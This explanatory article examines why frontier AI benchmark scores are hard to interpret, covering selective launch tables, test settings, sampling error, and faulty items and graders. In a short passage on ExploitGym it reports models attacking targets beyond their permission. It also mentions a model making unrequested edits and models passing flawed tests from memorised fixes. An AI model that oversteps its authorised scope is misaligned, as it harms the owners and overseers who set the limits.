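# Public capability benchmarks for frontier AI models and why their aggregate scores are hard to interpret

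## What a benchmark score is and how developers publish them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, run and graded in a fixed way, that people use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions to answer, faults to fix in real software, spreadsheets to build or simulated robots to steer. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, publish benchmark scores with every release. Outside organisations also run their own tests and often combine the results into a single index. A score is usually a percentage. A model with 96% on a science benchmark answered 96 of every 100 questions correctly under the conditions of that test. Many disputes about benchmarks concern those conditions.

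### From one task to a percentage

GPQA Diamond (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) consists of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. A GPQA Diamond item might describe three steps of a chemical synthesis and ask how many hydrogen signals the product would show in a spectrum, with four numbers to choose from.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs GPQA Diamond on many models, sends the model each question with instructions to reason first and finish with a line such as "Answer: C". It gives no worked examples or other standing instructions, and it leaves the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, at the supplier's default. A short program then looks for that line in the response and compares the letter with the answer key. It gives no credit for the reasoning or for a correct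 answer in the wrong form. This is why Yi-34B-Chat, an early open model, averaged 15% over 16 runs in the institute's older results, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. For most models, Epoch AI runs the whole test 16 times and reports the mean.

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, is closer to a programmer's everyday work. Its items come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems with it. Jimenez and colleagues looked for reported problems ("issues") in popular Python projects that a programmer had later fixed, with tests added to confirm the fix. For each one, they kept the text of the issue, the project's code from just before the fix, and the tests.

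Suppose an issue complains that a calendar library puts 29 February on the wrong weekday. The model receives the complaint and the whole repository, but not the tests. The software around the model, called the harness, lets it search files, run commands and edit code, usually up to some limit on steps or time. The model finds the faulty function, changes two lines and submits. A grading program applies the change to a clean copy of the repository and runs two groups of hidden tests. One group failed before the human programmer's repair and passed after it, so it checks that the fault has gone. The other group passed all along and checks that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes. A repair that puts the leap day right but upsets an unrelated date format scores zero, the same as no repair at all. (Auditors later found that some of the hidden tests reject correct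 repairs.)

The two benchmarks have little in common as tasks, but their scores have the same five parts.

| Part | GPQA Diamond, as Epoch AI runs it | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Science questions with four options | Reported faults in real Python projects |
| Harness | A prompt, no tools | A prompt, a copy of the repository, tools for searching, running and editing code, limits on steps or time |
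| Model settings | Default temperature, no standing instructions | Temperature and reasoning effort, which controls how much the model computes before it answers |
| Grader | A program that compares a letter with a key | Hidden software tests |
| Aggregation rule | Share of correct answers, averaged over repeated runs | Share of issues on which every test passes |

Other benchmarks use human graders or a judge, which is a language model with grading instructions and a scale. A change to any of the five parts can change the number while the model stays the same. The grader and the aggregation rule are easy to overlook because they apply only after the model has finished. Vellum, an AI software company, reproduced Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The model scored 77.9% with credit for partly finished tasks and 41.7% without it. The ranking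 of models can change too. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for 122 professional tasks, lists both a pass rate and a higher "score", which presumably gives credit for partial work. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 leads OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the pass rate, 43.4% to 42.6%, but trails it on the score, 71.6% to 73.1%.

### The table in a launch post

Most readers see these scores in a launch post, the web page where a developer announces a model. The developer usually publishes a system card with it, a much longer document that describes test methods and safety test results.

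Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. The announcement included a table of fourteen benchmarks, which the blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026) checked against Anthropic's other pages in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*. The table compared Fable 5.2 with two other Anthropic models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and Fable 5.2 had the best result on almost every benchmark. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI completes real freelance projects to a professional's standard, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, up from 17.9% for its predecessor. Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows,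 by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 narrowly beat it on one of two measures for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work.

Anthropic chose the table's rows and the competing models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported new highs on "third-party benchmarks" to business readers within the hour. Third parties may well have written the tests, but by Vonk's account Anthropic ran them all itself. Vonk also found that seven rows had a dash in place of a score for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. In the cybersecurity and biology rows, the score in the Fable column was for Mythos, the version that ordinary customers cannot get.

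OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The tables in its post, *GPT-6 Astra*, have forty rows, at least two dozen of which have no counterpart among Anthropic's fourteen benchmarks. Eight are labeled "internal", so outside testers can't run them. OpenAI has no row for AA-Briefcase, robotics or the Remote Labor Index, and Fable 5.2 made its biggest jumps on the last two. Both companies report AutomationBench and FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, but OpenAI used version 1.1 of FrontierCode and Anthropic used version 2.0. None of OpenAI's coding rows is a version of SWE-bench. Some of these differences reflect the two months between the posts.

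The choice of rivals matters as much as the choice of tests. The only Google model in OpenAI's tables is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has a score in eight of the forty rows. Thirteen rows have no competitor's score. Twelve of those show only that OpenAI's new model beat its old one, and the other gives only the new model's score. But OpenAI also published unfavorable results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

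### What a missing score can mean

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, compared Indian models with leading American and Chinese ones using only published scores, and found that some scores were missing. They point out that a missing score can mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer ran it and kept the result private, that the developer left it out for strategic reasons, or that the test did not apply to the model.

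The survey's own tables show how a missing score can mislead. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the Indian model Sarvam-105B scores 98.6, while the survey's four leading models have no score. Saturation is a more likely reason for the blanks than Sarvam-105B being the best of the five at mathematics. The best models all score near the top of the test, so it can no longer distinguish them, and their developers have stopped reporting it. GPQA Diamond seems to be reaching the same point. OpenAI still included it in September, with 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists it under "legacy" evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

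Cost is another reason for these gaps. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model produced 275 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure and price text) during the company's main set of tests. At the list price of $40 per million, the output alone would cost $11,000. A large developer could easily afford that, so cost probably explains more of the gaps in outsiders' tables than in launch posts. Epoch AI says it relies on others for some benchmarks because running them itself would be prohibitively expensive.

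Some blanks have specific causes. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science tests because, according to a footnote, those models refuse most of the questions. Vellum reports that Anthropic showed no competitors' scores for OSWorld 2.0 because the task files had changed since earlier releases. OpenAI's row for the same benchmark has a dash for Fable 5.1 and lists Opus 5 at 70.2%, while Anthropic reported 75.4%. OpenAI used an offline subset of the tasks with the official settings, whereas Anthropic's system card, according to OpenAI's footnote, used modified tasks and grading.

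The remaining reason for a missing score is that the developer chose not to publish it. This is the hardest reason to establish from outside, because a dash appears whether the developer withheld a bad result or never ran the test.

### Who else publishes scores, and who uses them

Outside publishers fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI runs several benchmarks with the same documented settings for every model, and for most of them it lets readers inspect the model's answers. Its results do not always match the developers'. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take three points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to test settings but could not identify which ones, because developers often do not publish theirs. Artificial Analysis runs nine benchmarks and combines them into a weighted average,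 the Intelligence Index. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of using an answer key. Visitors type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Owners of individual benchmarks, such as Snorkel AI, also keep leaderboards.

Independent testers cannot always test the model they intend to. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, several organisations found that it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every prompt. The problem has continued with later models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed that the model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance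 at Lower Cost* (2026) repeated OpenAI's caveat that Fable's results excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The two rankings are compatible because they use different tests.

Buyers use such scores to choose a model, preferably alongside its price. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists an average cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes per task for Fable 5.2. Investors read the scores as a sign of which company is ahead, and forecasters extrapolate from past scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at the test's release to 15.8% with Fable 5, and treats the rise as a signal of how fast AI agents are advancing. But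 the newer models also ran with a stronger harness, so the models may not account for the whole rise.

Scores also inform decisions about safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on the tests for "High" and "Critical" capability, two levels in the company's framework for deciding what safeguards a model needs. In September OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The European Union can consider benchmarks under its AI Act when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and so carries extra duties. Agarwal and Jain, who work at an Indian government agency, want public funders of AI to consider whether a developer discloses benchmark results. They found that only one of the twelve organisations that India's national programme supports publishes scores across several fields.

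### Capability, propensity and construct validity

These readers want to know different things, and two distinctions help separate their questions. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, with good prompting and tools. Propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. Passing a driving test shows that a learner can keep to the speed limit, but it doesn't measure their propensity to do so on an empty road at night.

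OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra report scores for both skill and conduct as percentages on the same page. The skill benchmark, ExploitGym, measures how often a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time. A variant of ExploitGym tests conduct by measuring how often a model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack, so a lower score is better. Astra scored 0.0% on this variant, compared with 48.2% for its predecessor.

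The other distinction is between a score and the property that people take it to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the score measures that property. A bathroom scale can measure weight precisely and still be a poor measure of fitness. Similarly, a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond is good evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice science questions, but much weaker evidence that it could do a scientist's job. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

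In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. The index may still rank the six correctly, but a top ranking did not mean that a model could do the work to that standard.

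## How test settings and sampling error change a score

In September 2026 Meta published a score of 50.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Anthropic's own figure was 26.9%. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that a gap this wide is unlikely to reflect the model alone. Meta also reported 46.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with Anthropic's 19.6%. Opus 5 scored higher than Sol in both tables, so whatever differed between the two set-ups roughly doubled the scores without changing the models' order. Other changes in settings do reorder models. Even if every setting were fixed, the score would still depend on which items happened to be in the test.

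### Harness and tools

The harness matters most on tasks with many steps, where it also determines how the model condenses earlier work when its memory fills up and what happens after an error. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI compared harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-item version of SWE-bench that human engineers checked. Changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15.

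Using the same harness for every model makes the comparison fairer, but that harness may suit some models badly and leave part of their capability unmeasured. A harness built for each model gives a closer measure of what the model can do, but its builder may tune it to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the coding benchmark of that name runs models in several harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so its leaderboard compares combinations of model and harness. For FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks, Anthropic ran its own models and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness.

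A harness can also run several copies of a model at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a team of ten copies scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and that the best single copy scored 3.1 points lower.

How much tools help depends on the test. On ArxivMath, a set of 49 questions from recent mathematics papers, Opus 5 already scored 90.8% without tools, which left little room for improvement, and it scored 91.3% with them.

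### Reasoning effort

More reasoning usually raises a model's score, up to a point. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but 97.5% at both settings on the older ARC-AGI-1. On FrontierBench, Opus 5 scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44.4% at the next setting and 43% at maximum. Anthropic describes the drop at maximum effort as within noise, which is reasonable for a benchmark with only 74 tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports a similar small drop at maximum effort on a coding index from Artificial Analysis.

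Opus 5 reached its best FrontierCode score, 53.4%, at medium effort, and its scores declined above high effort. According to Anthropic, the model made more changes at those settings than the task required, such as tidying up neighbouring code. The benchmark asks for mergeable changes, so its grader penalises unrequested edits, even good ones. When Anthropic added a short instruction to stay within the task's scope, the model recovered on most of the affected tasks. The lower scores, though presented as a measure of capability, thus came mainly from the model's propensity to do too much. Anthropic reported the scores without the extra instruction.

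The leaderboard doesn't show this decline. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition, which created the benchmark, runs each model five times at every effort level and reports the level with the best average. This is a fair way to measure what a model can achieve, but it slightly overstates the score, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to have benefited from chance. An index that takes each model's best score across settings has the same bias.

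### Number of attempts

Pass@1 is the share of items that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving an item on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and ten attempts, that comes to 89%.

Two models with the same pass@1 can be very different. One might always solve half of the items and never solve the others, which gives it 50% on both pass@1 and pass@10. Another might solve every item half of the time. Its pass@1 is also 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%. (Averaging five runs, as Anthropic and Cognition do, gives a steadier estimate of performance in one attempt. It isn't pass@5.)

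Pass@k is most informative where users can check the answers, for example with software tests, because they can then keep the attempt that worked. A majority vote needs no checker. The model answers k times and the harness submits the most common answer. This removes occasional errors but fails on any item where the model's most common answer is wrong. A review of ability measures by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI agents, quotes 2024 work by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who found that the share of problems solved at least once often kept rising as attempts increased across four orders of magnitude, while the score from majority voting levelled off after several hundred attempts.

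A model's score also depends on the feedback it gets between attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models resubmit answers and gave credit if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 9.3 points when the harness only confirmed that it had saved the answer, and 25.2 points when the harness also reported whether the answer was correct. In real use, there is seldom anyone who can tell the model whether its answer to a hard academic question is correct.

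### Time and token limits

A model that fails after reaching a limit on tokens, steps or time may be unable to do the task, or it may only have needed a higher limit. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared results under the usual limits with results under much higher ones. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total computation, counting an item as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

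| Benchmark | Usual limit and raised limit, in tokens | Gain from the raised limit, in points | One long run and ten short runs, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3%, 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7%, 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5%, 65.3% |
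| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7%, 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1%, 78.4% |

The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath row is based on only twelve problems. HealthBench gives partial credit, so McFadyen and colleagues had to choose a cut-off for a "solved" conversation in the last column. Even so, the benchmarks clearly differ in how they respond to longer runs and fresh starts. HealthBench scores barely improve with a longer run but improve a great deal with fresh starts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

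The measured gain also depends on the starting token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same experiments, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows hardly any gain for them because their usual limits are already near or above 10 million.

### The provider

A time limit also makes a score depend on how fast the server responds. Many companies offer access to models with downloadable weights. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each, and every model's score varied between providers. Some providers rejected requests because of heavy traffic, some returned empty or truncated answers, and others had a lower limit on response length than they advertised. In one case, a service that forwards requests to providers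 failed to pass on the effort setting, so OpenAI's open model gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

In one experiment, Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer. It doesn't normally do this in its published results, so the experiment shows what a careless tester might record. These failures were more common with new models than with established ones, which matters because people most want scores in the days after a release.

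The programming interface used to access a model can affect its score, even when the model's developer hosts it. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, between its own interface and the standard one most testers use. OpenAI put the gain from its newer interface at no more than 3% on SWE-bench Verified.

### o3-mini on FrontierMath

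Several of these settings probably contributed to a discrepancy in o3-mini's FrontierMath scores in early 2025. OpenAI announced that the model, at high effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. Without the tool, it solved 20%, even with eight attempts per problem. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, ran the model with its own harness and got 11%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different selection of problems, but it lacked the details to tell. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, later said that the high-scoring runs involved far longer reasoning than ordinary users could get. Later evidence makes that explanation plausible. FrontierMath's original harness allowed 100,000 tokens per problem. Testers have since moved to 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues still found sizeable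 gains beyond that. Both figures could be correct despite the 21-point gap, because one measured what OpenAI could get out of the model and the other measured what a customer could.

### Plotting score against computation

A model's score can depend on how much computation it uses during a test. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, the computer scientist Noam Brown argued that single numbers obscure trends in both capability and safety. He proposed evaluating models by plotting their performance against computation. He also wanted companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of computation.

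Developers already publish some charts of this kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* plots scores against cost per task at different effort settings. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Opus 5 beat the best result of the more expensive Claude Fable 5 at just over a third of the cost. A table of best scores would omit this difference in cost.

AISI's results show how much a model's estimated ability can depend on the token limit. The institute estimates each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task the model completes successfully 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the upward trend in time horizons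 over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

Two models' curves may cross, however, in which case the better model depends on the budget. METR's review also shows that each way of reducing a curve to a single number can fail. The score at a fixed cost is arbitrary if scores are still rising there. The cost of reaching a fixed score is undefined for a model that never reaches it. The score can instead be taken where the curve levels off, but some curves don't level off within the tested range. On AISI's suite of short cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

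How testers draw the curve also matters. They can record the score at each point in one long run, or make separate runs with different limits. METR warns that the results may differ because a model that is told its limit can plan for it. Nobody knows how large this effect is. The horizontal axis could show tokens, money or time, and METR argues that it should include all the resources used, such as those for any experiments the model runs.

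McFadyen and colleagues' curves also give credit from the moment a model first submits a correct answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. The curves can therefore never fall, so they can't show when extra effort makes results worse, as it did for Opus 5 on FrontierCode. When the team counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it.

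Finally, long runs are expensive. AISI is trying to predict their results from cheaper ones, but still lists this as an open question.

### Sampling error

Suppose that two testers agree on every setting but use different items of the same kind. Their scores will differ somewhat by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies standard statistics to this problem by treating a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that the model would get on the whole set. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

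SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

Scores on small benchmarks are noisy. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test with identical settings.

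Part of the noise comes from the choice of items and part from randomness in the model's answers. Running the test several times and averaging the scores reduces only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from zero to one. Two runs then cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four runs cut it by half, and further runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between items.

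The formula also assumes that the items are independent. MGSM, a mathematics test, has the same 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that fails a question in French is likely to fail it in German. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points for an Anthropic model when treating all 2,500 items as independent. Grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error. The formula may also understate the error on software benchmarks that take many items from one project.

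### Comparing two models

A comparison of two models has more noise than either score alone. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For two models that score about 80% on 500 items, this gives 2.5 points. A 2-point lead would mean very little.

But two models that take the same test face the same items, and they usually find the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking at each item in turn. Suppose that one model scores 81% and the other 79%, and that they disagree on 40 of the 500 items. The better model alone solves 25 of these and the weaker model alone solves 15. The other 460 items show no difference. If b and c are the two numbers of one-sided successes, then

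gap = (b − c)/n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

The gap is 10/500, or 2.0 points, and its standard error is √(40 − 0.2)/500, or about 1.3 points. Pairing has halved the standard error without adding items. But the lead is only 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

Combining pairing with repeated runs reduces the standard error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging over repeated answers lowers the paired standard error on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

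Miller also calculates that a test needs 969 items to detect a true 3-point difference 80% of the time, if scores are moderately correlated and free of random variation in the answers. That figure is too high because the calculation subtracts too little for the correlation. The paper's stated assumptions give about 730. Many benchmarks in current launch tables have far fewer items than either number.

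Marie collected four scores on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, from the launches of early September 2026: 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so with one run per model each score has a standard error of just over 4 points. Muse Spark's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to one or two tasks. The standard error of that difference is 5.8 points if the errors are independent, so the top three models are effectively tied.

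Fable 5.1 trails Muse Spark by 8 points, or nine tasks. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is 6.0 points and the result is inconclusive. If the models are compared task by task, the standard error depends on how often one solved a task that the other failed. If that happened on 21 tasks, with Muse Spark solving 15 and Fable 5.1 solving 6, the standard error would be 4.0 points and the gap would just pass the usual threshold for significance. If it happened on 35 tasks, split 22 to 13, the gap would fall short of the threshold. Averaging over five runs, as Anthropic did for Opus 5 on this benchmark, could reduce the errors by roughly a third. Even a statistically significant gap would not show that a difference between the models caused it, because the four developers did not test under the same conditions. Marie found that the developers had taken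 many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from one another's announcements.

Readers can't make the paired calculation themselves because a launch table gives only totals, not the result on each task. They seldom get standard errors either. In its summary table for Opus 5, Anthropic states that most of its own scores are averages of five trials and that rivals' scores come from their developers or from leaderboards, but it gives no standard errors. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for calculating standard errors, describes reporting scores without error bars as the general practice. Epoch AI does show error bars on its charts, but they extend only one standard error each way, so they are about half as wide as a 95% interval.

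Published error bars can also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation software understates them by 40 to 60%. An error bar for each model would not be enough to compare every pair, because the error of a difference depends on how often the two models succeed on the same questions. Miller therefore recommends that developers publish the paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores.

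## Faulty items and graders

Standard errors account for chance but assume that the grader marks every answer correctly. If an answer key is wrong or a hidden test rejects correct solutions, adding items or runs won't remove the error. In 2026, three audits of well-known benchmarks found far more faulty items than people had expected from earlier reviews.

### How an item can be wrong

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and in 61 cases the answer the models shared was right. A wrong key lowers the score of a model that answers correctly. It also raises the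 score of a model that gives the same wrong answer, either by mistake or because it has memorised the key.

In software benchmarks, hidden tests may require details that the task never mentions. One task in Django, a framework for building websites, is to stop a date field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. A repair passes the hidden test only if it returns the string "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a repair could just as well return whatever the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but that repair would fail the test even though it stops the crash.

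Prompts that omit or contradict something the tests check also lower scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes one fault in a function, but the human programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault described and still failed. It can be hard to say whether the test or the prompt is at fault in such cases, because either a looser test or an extra sentence in the prompt would solve the problem. OpenAI classified them as "wide tests" in February and as "underspecified prompts" in July.

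Lax tests raise scores. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue about how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches (submitted code changes) passed even though they left out the conversion to text and would fail on a password stored as a number. Graders outside software engineering can be lax too. *Veritas* (2026) describes one that checks a list of genes without penalizing wrong entries.

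### SWE-bench Verified and its ceiling

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty items from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it re-examined the 138 tasks that o3, one of its models from 2025, had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The review found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, in 26 they checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention, and 7 had other problems.

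One of the 49 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request to show type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds, in the diagrams that pylint draws. The human programmer's repair added a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the test file imports it, so a repair that does the same job under another name crashes the test file before any test runs.

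The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%, still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed". An audit of failures misses most lax tests, because those show up as passes.

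Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge all 500 tasks, using each task's description and tests to decide whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. Both judges answered no for 117 tasks, or 23%. On a separate set of tasks with known labels, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions to the public leaderboard. This time 61% passed. Some of those patches may be wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges, so the second step is not a fully independent check on the first.

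OpenAI's count allows a simple estimate of the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score that a perfect solver could get. If nobody could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling would be

(500 − 82)/500 = 83.6%

The top score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. By this calculation, the leading model had only 13 or 14 sound tasks left to solve, and the slow progress was due more to flaws in the benchmark than to limits in the models.

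But the calculation assumes that a flawed task is impossible. If a fraction f of the items are flawed and a perfect solver would still pass a fraction q of those, then

ceiling = 1 − f(1 − q)

OpenAI already had evidence that q was above zero, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling was at least 89.8%. By September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a model-testing company, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, or 485 tasks. Even if Opus 5 solved all 418 other tasks, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones, which puts q above 0.8. A model can pass an overly strict test by guessing the expected detail, inferring it from the surrounding code or remembering the original fix from training.

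### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, which were unpublished, and its graders compare only the final answer with a reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Earlier estimates were 7% to 10%, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*.

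Humans then reviewed the set. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dated 12 June, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In the hardest tier, 19 of the 50 problems (38%) needed correction or removal, compared with 128 of the 300 others (43%). Models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking changed little.

The time needed to solve the problems helps explain the low early estimates. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, so checking every answer by solving the problem again would have taken a great deal of expert time. Models that can solve many of the problems make errors much easier to find. OpenAI makes the same point about software benchmarks.

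### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, a professional software engineer had clarified every task description, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that each problem was solvable.

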